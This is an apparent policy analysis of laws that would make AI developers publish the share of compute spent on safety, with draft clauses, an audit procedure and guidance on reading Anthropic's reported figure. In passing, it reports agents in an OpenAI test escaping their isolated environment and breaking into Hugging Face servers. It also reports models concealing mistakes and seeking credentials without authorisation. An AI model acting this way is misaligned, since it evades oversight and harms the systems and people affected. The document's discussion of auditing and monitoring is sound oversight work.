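A law with its own definition is easier to defend. The company would count chip-hours that fit a description in the statute and could add that it disagreed with the description. Chip-hours are also facts about how a business uses its equipment, while the reports in *X Corp.* concerned decisions about other people's speech. Courts apply a more lenient test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), when a law requires a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about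 the terms of its services. But a safety share is not obviously information about the terms of a service, so a company could concede that every number was a fact and still argue that the lenient test does not apply.

The litigation over Congolese minerals shows where a law might fail. A federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled in 2014, and again in 2015, that the government could not make companies describe their products as not having been "found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court held that the phrase was not neutral because it implied moral responsibility for a war, but it left most of the reporting duty in place. By the same reasoning, a column headed "Safety compute" would be legally riskier than columns headed "Interpretability experiments" and "Tests for dangerous capabilities", which readers could add up themselves.

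This conflicts with accuracy. A definition based on the main purpose of the work, like the illustrative clause given earlier, produces a more accurate safety figure than a list of activities, but it makes the company state its motives. A list is closer to plain fact but goes out of date sooner. A cautious legislator might put a list of activities in the mandatory table and let companies choose whether to classify their work by purpose.

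### Federal override and antitrust

A federal AI law could override a state's disclosure duty. California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state ones. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a regulation that Congress has authorised, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution.

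Federal proposals differ in how much they would leave to the states. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong as its own plan, and would limit the override to the safety functions that the federal law covers. Under ARI's plan, complying with a federal rule satisfies a state requirement only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and is at least as protective. Suppose New York required developers to publish their safety share, and federal law required the confidential filing that ARI proposes. New York could argue that its duty survives because a filing nobody outside the government can read protects the public less. A federal law that overrode all state rules on frontier AI would end the New York duty regardless of that argument.

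States can reduce the conflict by accepting a federal report in place of their own. SB 53 does this for incident reports if the federal standard is equivalent or stricter, and the New York and Illinois texts have similar provisions. A disclosure duty could do the same and require the federal figure to be public.

Antitrust law is a problem only if companies act together. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, US courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal without considering its benefits. If five developers agreed that each would devote at least 10 percent of its compute to safety, a court might see this as a limit on the other 90 percent, particularly if the companies wanted to slow development. The firm contrasts an agreement to restrict output with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would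 be more likely to weigh the benefits of the second kind against the harm to competition.

If AI developers agreed among themselves only to publish these figures, they would still face some antitrust risk, because competitors can break the law by exchanging sensitive information that helps them coordinate. Published totals for past quarters are much less useful for coordinating than private forecasts of next year's training runs. If a statute requires each company to publish, there is no agreement between them to challenge. Companies can also lobby together for such a statute, since the Supreme Court has long held that antitrust law generally does not punish competitors for petitioning the government.

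### Clauses for a workable duty

The following outline uses the narrower options from each of these disputes. It leaves out the definitions of safety compute and mixed jobs.

> 1. This duty applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with its affiliates, spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the past year.
> 2. Within 45 days of the end of each quarter, the developer must publish its total chip-hours, and the chip-hours it used for customers, research, undivided work and idle capacity.
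> 3. In the same report, the developer must state the chip-hours it used for each safety activity listed in the regulations.
> 4. The developer must publish its method and chip-conversion ratios. If it changes either, it must recalculate the previous four quarters.
> 5. The developer may redact project descriptions to protect trade secrets or public safety. It may not redact the figures in clauses 2 and 3.
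> 6. The developer must keep its records for five years and show them to the regulator and to an independent auditor. It may not punish an employee who reports an error.
> 7. A developer that publishes a materially false or misleading figure must pay up to twice the rental value of the misreported chip-hours. It owes nothing for an honest error that it corrects within 30 days of discovering it.
> 8. A low safety share is not a violation. A developer may publish comments beside its figures.
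> 9. A federal report satisfies this duty if it contains the same figures and is public.
> 10. If a court strikes down one clause, the others remain in force.

Clause 1 uses spending instead of revenue because a company can do a lot of research before it has many customers. The existing state laws would exempt such a company from their strictest duties until its revenue passed $500 million. The $1 billion figure comes from Anthropic's plan, which would use it as an alternative to a revenue threshold.

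The word "materially" in clause 7 needs a number. One option is to treat an error as material if it changes any reported line by more than a tenth, so a company with a true share of 6 percent could report anything from 5.4 to 6.6 percent without a penalty. Linking the fine to the value of the misreported compute removes most of the incentive to cheat. At the spending Tom's Hardware estimates for Anthropic, one percentage point of research compute is worth about $30 million a quarter, so the maximum fine for misreporting that much would be about $60 million. Overstating the share would then cost more than providing the chips, if the regulator was likely enough to discover it. The fine would also grow with the company, while a fixed maximum of $1 million would deter less each year.

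Clause 3 is separate from clause 2 so that a court could strike down clause 3 alone. If judges decided that a requirement to report compute by safety activity was compelled speech, companies would still have to publish how much compute they used for research and for customers.

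## Checking a reported figure

An outside auditor with the right to see a company's records still needs a way to test the published figure against them. Lifland says the auditor has to confirm both that the visible compute is allocated as the company claims and that the company isn't using other compute out of sight. Dean and Larsen turn this into a four-step procedure for VCAD. They published it quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

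### From job log to published report

First, the company builds a database with an entry for every job that runs on its chips. Each entry lists the chip-hours, chip type and time window. The other fields depend on the kind of job.

| Kind of job | What else the log records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started |
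| Serving customers | Customer's account, model, amount of text, transcript if the company may keep it, and whether the company trains on it |
| Internal inference | Account, model, amount of text, transcript on the same condition, whether it feeds into training, and research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, amount of text, transcript on the same condition, and the jobs it watches |

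One sample entry is a training job that took 96,000 hours on GB200 chips. In the second step, the company converts those hours to a common unit. At Epoch AI's ratio, this job would count as about 243,000 H100-hours. AI models and human reviewers then classify each job as capabilities or non-capabilities work. The company adds up the results and estimates how much of its fleet was idle to produce a breakdown like the illustrative one with 4 percent for non-capabilities research.

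The third step is a public report, perhaps every two weeks. It gives the breakdown and the chip ratios, and explains how the company made the estimate and how the auditor checked it. It also lists discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, gives an estimated error rate, and describes about 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects.

The outside auditor verifies the figure in the fourth step, but much of that work has to happen before publication, because the report includes the auditor's unresolved questions. A two-week cycle means 26 rounds a year, so an auditor could probably keep up only by testing the logging system itself and then examining a small sample of jobs each round.

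### How the figure goes wrong

Dean and Larsen's diagram of the procedure marks seven kinds of attack. Five affect the logging. The other two, compute from outside the company and mislabeled capability work, affect the step from the database to the published figure.

Random labeling mistakes tend to raise the reported safety share, because a company has so much more capabilities compute to mislabel. Suppose reviewers mislabeled 2 percent of all research compute. In the illustrative company, 1.28 of the 64 points of capabilities research would move into the non-capabilities line, and only 0.08 of the 4 points there would move out. The company would report 5.2 points instead of 4, an overstatement of 30 percent. With a 5 percent error rate, it would report 7 points. An auditor can estimate the error rate by reclassifying a random sample of all research jobs by hand, and can then correct the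 total. With a known error rate of 2 percent, 5.2 points becomes 4 again ((5.2 − 0.02 × 68) ÷ 0.96).

Capability work labeled as safety is harder to detect, because the people who chose the labels may also have written the project descriptions. The links between jobs in the log can help. If a "safety" job produced data used to train the next model, or if the pre-training team launched most of the follow-up jobs, the auditor has a reason to ask what the project was for. These links don't prove that the label was false, since other teams can find uses for real safety work.

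Auditors need a different check to find compute left out of the accounts. An auditor who knows how many chips a company has can work out how many hours the log should contain. A fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents supplies about 571 million H100-hours in two weeks, so if running jobs and idle chips added up to only 500 million, some 12 percent of the hours would be missing. This check does not reveal chips the auditor doesn't know about, but payments to cloud providers and contractors might. So might payments for other companies' models, which Lifland says a company could use for its own AI research.

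Agents may also use outside chips without any person choosing to. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They ran code on dozens of servers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). No invoice would cover compute obtained this way.

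Customer traffic is counted on the wrong line if the company later trains on it, since the same chip-hours both served a customer and produced training data. The log has a field for this. But some customers' contracts forbid the company to keep transcripts, so the auditor can see how much text passed through but not what it contained. The auditor would have to trace the datasets in each training run back to their sources. The company's own researchers might also use the public version of a model, and their work would look like customer traffic unless the auditor could tell which accounts were theirs.

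### What 30 projects can show

The company would draw the 30 projects in proportion to their compute. If each draw is independent, a project with a tenth of the non-capabilities compute has a 96 percent chance of appearing at least once, and one with a hundredth has a 26 percent chance.

A sample of this size will probably detect widespread mislabelling but can't measure it precisely. If 5 percent of the non-capabilities compute has the wrong label, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one of the 30 draws will be mislabelled. If 3 of the 30 are capability projects, the best estimate is that 10 percent of the compute is mislabelled, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 percent.

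If the auditor finds no errors, it can be 95 percent confident that less than about 10 percent of the line is mislabelled. A company reporting 4 percent would then have a true share of at least 3.6 percent, which is precise enough for most readers. The calculation assumes that reviewers would recognise a capability project from its description. If they recognised only half of them, the limit would be about 19 percent, and the true share could be as low as 3.2 percent.

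Sampling can also deter false labels. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online essay about verification between states, uses a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell in which cheaters want above all to avoid discovery. The deterrent is the likelihood of detection multiplied by the loss it would cause the cheater. With a fine of twice the rental value of the misreported chips, like the one in the outline clauses, cheating would no longer be profitable once the chance of detection passed one half.

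The sample comes only from projects that the company placed in the non-capabilities line, so it can't reveal missing chips, reused customer traffic, or safety research that the company filed under capabilities. A company that cared about its reputation might want an auditor to sample the capabilities jobs too, in case some should have been counted as safety research.

### The 6 percent error

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that further auditing measures could "limit error to ~6%" even under that pressure. VCAD was still a proposal when they made this claim, so they supported it with argument rather than a trial.

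Their summary of the claim leaves out what the 6 percent is a percentage of, which matters a great deal for a safety share. If it is 6 percent of the safety line, the error is harmless, because a reported 4 percent would mean something between 3.8 and 4.2 percent. If it is 6 percent of the capabilities line, which is 66 points with reused customer traffic included, the error is about 4 points, as much as all the safety research in the example. If it is 6 percent of total compute, the error is larger than the whole safety line. One of the last two is more likely, since the procedure is meant to verify a limit on capabilities compute.

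The effect of an error of 6 points also depends on how it arises. The table applies three cases to the illustrative company.

| Source of a 6-point error | Safety share, reported | Safety share, true | Capabilities share, reported | Capabilities share, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research labelled as safety | 10.0% | 4.0% | 60.0% | 66.0% |
| Capability research on chips outside the accounts | 4.0% | 3.8% | 66.0% | 67.9% |
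| Customer traffic that the company trained on without recording it | 4.0% | 4.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% |

Labelling capabilities research as safety research makes the reported safety share two and a half times the true one, while hidden chips and reused traffic barely affect it. An auditor who only has to confirm the safety share should therefore spend most of their time checking the labels. All three practices understate capabilities compute, so a regulator enforcing a cap has to look hardest for compute that the company has disguised or left out.

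A cap can still be useful with an error of this size. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting capabilities compute to 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. If a company really used 21 percent, capability would advance at about 56 percent of its former speed instead of 48 percent under Gan's square-root assumption, so the cap would still achieve most of the intended slowdown. A regulator could also set the cap at 9 percent to be confident that nobody exceeded 15.

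A small safety floor leaves no room for a large measurement error. If the error were 6 points, a company with no safety research could appear to meet a floor of 5 percent. From a disclosed share of 4 percent, readers would learn only that the true share was between zero and 10 percent, which nearly every frontier developer could claim.

Dean and Larsen's doubts about the basic procedure concern its use in a slowdown. It might be adequate for a law that only requires companies to publish their figures, since they would have less reason to cheat. But almost all of the remaining incentive to cheat would be on the safety figure, where a few percentage points make the most difference. A disclosure law should therefore require a separate error estimate for that figure, in chip-hours, because a single error rate for the whole breakdown could look small even if the safety figure were almost worthless.

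### Checks beyond the audit

Auditors can compare the company's logs with several other kinds of evidence, most of which are better for checking totals than purposes.

| Check | Total compute | Customers or research | Safety or capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor with the job logs | Yes, for chips the auditor knows about | Yes | Partly, from project records |
| Embedded evaluators | Partly | Yes, with access to the logs | Yes, with access to staff and plans |
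| Whistleblowers and interviews | Partly, if staff know of hidden chips | Yes | Yes, if staff speak openly |
| Outside estimates from power and spending | Roughly | Only where the accounts separate them | No |
| Power meters and network monitors | Yes, once the technology is ready | Perhaps | No |
| Records made by the chips | Yes, once the technology is ready | Yes | Only what the code and data reveal |

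### People inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an independent specialist who works inside the company. In Amodei's version, as Holland & Knight describe it, organisations such as METR would have ongoing, employee-like access to internal systems, training processes and safety practices. The evaluator could read the message in which a team first proposed a project, or ask the researchers what they hoped to learn, which would be much better evidence of the project's purpose than a label in a database.

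Outside evaluators have already had some access. METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page report on the Hugging Face incident, Broadband Breakfast notes. METR also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents by trying to defeat it, and thezvi thought afterward, in *AI #192*, that there was more work to do. METR's October assessment of Anthropic relied on evidence that the company heavily redacted before publication. None of these projects was about how companies divide compute between safety and capability, so nobody knows how well evaluators would judge it.

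The terms of future access are unsettled. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that companies had not yet worked out how to fund evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would report to. Thezvi's *AI #197* says OpenAI has since allowed at least some form of embedded evaluators. Evaluators who depend on the company for money and access have a reason to avoid disputes over labels, even though those disputes are where their judgment would be useful. A law could reduce this problem by having a regulator choose the evaluators or by paying them from a fee on all large developers.

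Employees can also check purpose, because they usually know what their projects are for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use. Their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those responsible. A large mislabelled programme involves many people, which makes a report more likely. But staff who have gradually come to believe that their work on model accuracy is safety research would see nothing to report. Interviews could reveal this, because an auditor who asked ten people on the same project about its purpose might get several different answers.

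Staff also need to feel safe talking to outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that fear is widespread, staff will report fewer errors than a legal right to do so would suggest.

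### Estimates from outside

Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, into a number of chips by inferring the mix of chip types from Nvidia's sales over time. As a check, it makes a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and the rental price of chips. The two estimates are close for the end of 2025, at 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100-equivalents, but about a third apart for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.

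Company accounts allow a similar check. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At Epoch AI's 2024 prices of $1.50 to $2.50 an hour, that would pay for roughly 0.8 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents running throughout the half-year. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 is more than a million. The two figures are at least compatible, although the prices are old and the spending covers more than chips.

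If a company with a true safety share of 4 percent left a quarter of its chips out of the report, and all of those chips were doing capability research, its share would appear as 5.3 percent (4 ÷ 75). Epoch AI's range for OpenAI is wide enough to include a total that is too low by that much. Even an exact total would not show whether a company had relabelled capability research as safety, and relabelling 4 percent of its compute would double the share. The estimates are also not fully independent, because OpenAI supplied the power figures, so a company that understated both its power and its chip-hours would appear consistent.

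### Measurements from chips and data centres

Technical verification would have the equipment itself produce evidence of how a company used it. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe three approaches. Security features built into AI chips could log the chips' activity. Devices on the network could intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job. Sensors such as power meters could estimate how much computing a data centre did, while trusted chips elsewhere re-ran parts of the declared jobs to check the results.

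Re-running one-thousandth of the 286 million H100-hours that OpenAI's fleet could supply in a week would take 286,000 H100-hours and cost about $570,000 at $2 an hour. A small nonprofit evaluator could not pay this out of its own budget.

None of the three approaches is ready to use against a determined cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that companies or states could get round the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research makes substantial progress. The Institute for Progress lists faster development of verification technology among the policy areas in Noahpinion. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that expert estimates for hardware verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Simpler versions might be enough for a domestic law, which needs less protection against sabotage because the government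 can inspect the data centre and prosecute the company.

Even perfect verification tools would mostly check totals. The UN board thinks it is possible, or soon will be, to verify how a developer divides compute between training and inference. That split would not give the safety share, because safety and capability teams both train and run models. The board adds that power meters and network monitors can't show what a chip is computing. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system that rival states could add to existing data centres without exposing their secrets. Cankaya expects that checking only broad totals, such as the fraction of compute used for training, would not be enough even for agreements unrelated to safety research.

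Another obstacle is that safety projects can be small. Baker and colleagues concentrate on uses of thousands of chips for several months, because those matter for building frontier models. A thousand chips running for two months supply about 1.46 million chip-hours, about 160 times what Anthropic's project on weak supervisors probably used. Methods designed to detect such large uses would miss a project of that size, although many small projects together could make up most of a company's safety compute.

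Cryptography could help an auditor check the stated purpose of a project. If a company recorded the purpose in a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, the auditor could confirm that the record was made before the job began, though not that it was honest. Confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips, lets two parties run code they have both reviewed on data that each keeps private. A company and an auditor could use it to add up the chip-hours in each category without the auditor seeing any individual project. But the total would be only as accurate as the company's labels for its projects, and the auditor would have to see some projects to check those labels.

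How many project records an auditor should see is partly a political decision. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections gave assurance but also opportunities for spying, and neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspection. AI companies have similar reasons to limit auditors' access, and the records that would settle whether a project is safety research are among their most sensitive.

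## Reading a published safety share

Anthropic's estimate of the share of its compute spent on safety in one week of July 2026 appears to be the only such figure that any frontier developer had published by November. Anthropic released it on 17 September, along with measurements of how much of its research AI performs and how well the company oversees its agents. News outlets soon gave three different accounts of the estimate.

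### What the 6 percent covers

The estimate is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July that went to safety work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation. Because the total excludes compute used to serve customers, the classifiers that screen customer requests probably fall outside the figure. Anthropic also left work that served safety and capability equally out of the safety count. If such work took 4 percent of research compute, counting half of it as safety would raise the share from 6 to 8 percent, and counting all of it would raise the share to 10 percent.

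The rule for mixed work can only lower the figure, but random labeling mistakes tend to raise it. At the 2 percent error rate in the earlier audit example, a reported 6 percent would mean a true share of about 4.2 percent ((6 − 2) ÷ 0.96). Readers therefore need to know both how the company defined the labels and who assigned them.

Outside figures give a rough idea of the amount behind the percentage. Tom's Hardware's estimate of Anthropic's research spending in the first half of 2026 works out to roughly $228 million a week, and 6 percent of that is about $14 million. Epoch AI's estimate of the company's chips gives a similar result. If Anthropic had a million H100-equivalents and used 4 percent of all its compute for safety, the safety share would be 40,000 of them, or 6.7 million chip-hours a week, worth about $13 million at $2 an hour. Both results are probably low for July, because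 Anthropic's compute was growing quickly.

### The 12 percent

Anthropic's post also contained a figure of about 12 percent, most likely the safety share of AI-driven research. The clearest wording is in *אנתרופיק מציגה*, published in the Israeli business newspaper Globes the day after the post, which reports that about 12 percent of the compute for "AI-driven" research and development went to safety. More than five weeks after the post, EconoTimes took the figure for the share of research compute that AI-driven research used. The slip is understandable, because the EconoTimes article also notes that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and anyone considering such a limit would want to know how large that share already is.

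The two percentages don't reveal it, but they do restrict what the rest of Anthropic's research can look like.

| AI-driven part of research compute | Safety share of AI-driven research | Safety share of all other research |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 12% | 4.0% |
| 40% | 12% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 12% | 0% |

In every row, safety takes 6 percent of all research compute. Suppose the second row is right, and AI-driven research then grows from a quarter to half of research compute while safety keeps 12 percent of AI-driven research and 4 percent of the rest. The overall safety share would rise from 6 to 8 percent (half of 12 plus half of 4), although priorities within each kind of research had not changed.

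Scripps News reported 6 to 12 percent for safety monitoring. The two percentages are shares of different totals, so they do not form a range. Neither total is all of Anthropic's computing resources.

### Figures from other companies

Mistakes like these matter more when readers compare companies. OpenAI's nearest figure does concern monitoring. Constantin reports an overhead of about 20 percent, which OpenAI says it will not bill to customers. That percentage is relative to the monitored work alone. If OpenAI monitored a tenth of its research compute in this way, monitoring would take 2 percent of the total (2 ÷ 102). If it monitored half, monitoring would take 9 percent (10 ÷ 110). If readers compared the 20 percent directly with the Scripps version of Anthropic's figure, OpenAI would seem to spend about two or three times as much on monitoring as Anthropic does.

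OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for publishing perplexity as a shared industry measurement. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text, and lower values mean better predictions. On the company's main test data, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8. Outsiders can use these numbers to judge how far pre-training has advanced, but not how a company divides its chips or how much work went into making the models safe.

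In the post, OpenAI accepts that publishing perplexity gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, but considers shared safety measures urgent enough to outweigh that. A quarterly safety share would reveal much less about the strength of a company's models, so it is hard to see why OpenAI would need to keep its own secret.

In the week of Anthropic's post, OpenAI also disclosed six incidents in which its models had behaved in unexpected or worrying ways, such as concealing mistakes and seeking credentials without authorisation. A reader may well learn more from these reports of outcomes than from a share of compute, but they don't include one. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable figure either, so readers can't tell whether 6 percent is high or low for the industry.

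### Share against amount

Suppose a company's compute triples from 100 units to 300 while its safety share falls from 10 to 6 percent. Its safety compute grows from 10 units to 18, a factor of 1.8, while everything else grows from 90 units to 282, a factor of 3.1. The company could truthfully announce that it had almost doubled its safety compute, even though it had cut the share by two-fifths, as a critic could point out.

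Whether a reader should care more about the share or the amount depends partly on how safety research works. In Gan's model, learning about safety depends on the share of compute that goes to it, not the amount. On that assumption, the company in the example learns more slowly than before, even with 1.8 times as much safety compute. If the amount matters instead, it learns faster. The amount seems more relevant to a project of fixed size, such as studying how one existing model represents a lie, and the share to work that grows with the company, such as testing every new model and every new kind of agent. There is little evidence about the balance between the two in practice.

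A company that reports a larger safety share than another does not necessarily devote more compute to safety. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent corresponded to roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents, if the company meant to use them continuously. Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute corresponds to roughly 40,000. The smaller share may represent twice as many chips because compute grew in the three years between the two figures.

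Fast growth also makes a falling safety share easy to excuse. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew by a factor of 4.25 in 2025. At that rate, a company could cut its safety share from 10 to 2.4 percent within a year (10 ÷ 4.25) without reducing the amount of compute it uses for safety. Growth may slow, however. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and thinks the top developers may hold a much larger part within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on how many chips the world produces. If a company's compute grew by only 30 percent in a year, a fall in its safety share from 10 percent to below 7.7 percent would mean that it had cut the amount too.

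### Whether a higher share means lower risk

Gan's 2026 model explicitly links a safety share to the risk that humans permanently lose control of AI. It follows one company through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the top experts. This takes 18 months at the model's starting shares. Part of the risk builds up with every month that a capable AI model is in use, and part comes with each increase in capability, however fast the company gets there. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both kinds of risk from then on.

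In the model, a regulator limits how much customers may lose. In the main comparison, the limit is 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. Gan values services by the square root of the compute behind them, so the customers' share of compute can fall from 45 to about 35.2 percent, and the safety share can rise from 5 to 14.8 percent. Keeping it there throughout the period lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. To reach the 51 percent mentioned earlier with the same loss to customers, the company has to use more of the safety compute early in the period. An annual average would not show this timing.

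The model adds up risk as a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*).

Almost tripling the safety share lowers the hazard from 1.39 (a probability of 75 percent) to 0.86 (57.7 percent), a cut of about 38 percent. If the starting probability were 25 percent, the same proportional cut in the hazard would lower it to about 16 percent. Moving the same number of chips would then reduce the probability by 9 percentage points instead of 17.

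The 18 months, the square-root rule for the pace of research, and the rate at which safety compute turns into useful knowledge are assumptions, as is the starting probability. Gan took the scenario from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Nobody has fitted the model to a real company's record, so it can't show that Anthropic would be safer at 14.8 percent than it is now. Gan's percentage is also a share of all compute, while Anthropic's estimate uses a different base. On Gan's base, Anthropic's estimate comes to about 4 percent, slightly below the model's starting point.

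Spillover from safety work into capability weakens the result. If safety compute contributes a fifth as much to capability as capability research does, as the AI Futures Project assumed for its floors, raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent would lift the effective amount of capability research from 51 points to about 53, and capability would advance about 2 percent faster. If safety compute contributed half as much, the increase would be about 4.6 percent. A regulator who wanted to keep the original pace would also have to cut capability research. These effects are small beside the 38 percent cut in hazard, but they could be much larger if a safety project produced a better training method.

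In practice, a rising share can be a sign of trouble. Constantin traces OpenAI's new monitoring to the break-in at Hugging Face and to strong test results from an unreleased model. OpenAI could not rule out that this model's cyber abilities were "critical". It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. Each of these steps would probably have raised its safety share. A ranking of companies by safety share that month might have put OpenAI near the top just after it had discovered that its safeguards were inadequate.

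### Whether publication changes conduct

No law yet requires AI developers to publish a safety share, so nobody can measure how they would respond to such a requirement. The nearest case with good evidence is mandatory reporting of the gender pay gap, which is the difference between men's and women's average hourly pay as a percentage of men's. Like a safety share, the pay gap is a percentage that a company calculates from its own records. Under these laws, companies can be penalized for failing to report, but not for having a large gap.

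British employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish their gender pay gaps since 2018. In *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2025) compared employers somewhat above and somewhat below that size, before and after the law. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any extra change among the larger employers is the effect of the law. They found that the law closed about 19 percent of the pay gap, because men's pay grew more slowly.

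A Danish law of 2006 required firms with at least 35 employees to give their staff pay statistics by sex. Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?*, found that the pay gap between men and women fell by about 2 percentage points, or 13 percent of its previous level, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. Productivity also fell, but profits did not change.

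In Austria, by contrast, Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha (2023), in *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?*, found no effect from a 2011 law that requires larger firms to write internal reports on pay. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out a narrowing of more than 0.4 percentage points. Staff are not allowed to share the reports with outsiders, which may explain the result. This fits the British evidence, where the employers most exposed to public scrutiny seemed to reduce their gaps most. But secrecy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Danish statistics also went to staff and not to the public, and they did have an effect.

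How the pay gap closed matters more for AI than the exact numbers. Suppose men earn £20 an hour on average and women £17, a gap of 15 percent. If women's pay rises by 3 percent and men's by only 1 percent, the gap falls to 13.3 percent, but women earn no more than if everyone's pay had risen by 3 percent. An AI company could likewise raise its safety share by growing its capability research more slowly, without giving safety researchers anything extra. That would please people who want slower AI progress but not those who want more safety research. Chip-hours for each kind of work would show why the share had risen.

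The comparison with pay has other limits. British employers calculate the gap from payroll records with a formula set by the government, so they have little room to relabel anything. Staff who see a large gap can ask for a raise or leave, but most of the people safety research protects don't work for the company. The studies also relied on a large number of employers close to a size threshold. A law on frontier AI would cover perhaps a dozen companies, all far above any threshold, and there would be no comparable companies outside the law. Requiring each company to include figures for the year before the law took effect would at least give researchers a baseline.

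If disclosure raised a safety share in the same proportion as it reduced the British and Danish pay gaps, a share of 6 percent would become about 7. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion to apply, but an effect of that size would be far smaller than the increase a 25 percent floor would require.

### Questions to ask about any figure

Someone who comes across a published safety share can ask the following questions:

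1. What is the total, and how many chip-hours does it contain? Without the chip-hours, nobody can convert one company's percentage to another's base.
2. Which dates does the figure cover, and did the company fix them in advance? Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which would make its July week easier to interpret.
3. Who sorted the jobs, and how often would a second person have sorted them differently?
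4. How much work served both safety and capability, and where did the company count it?
5. Have the chip-hours for safety grown faster or more slowly than those for capability research?
6. What else happened in the period? A pause in training, a serious incident or a new definition can each move the share.
7. Who outside the company checked the figure, and what did the company withhold from readers?

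METR's October assessment of Anthropic is a useful model for the last question. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor measurements such as the compute split, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Those evaluators could attach the same kind of table to the next safety share.
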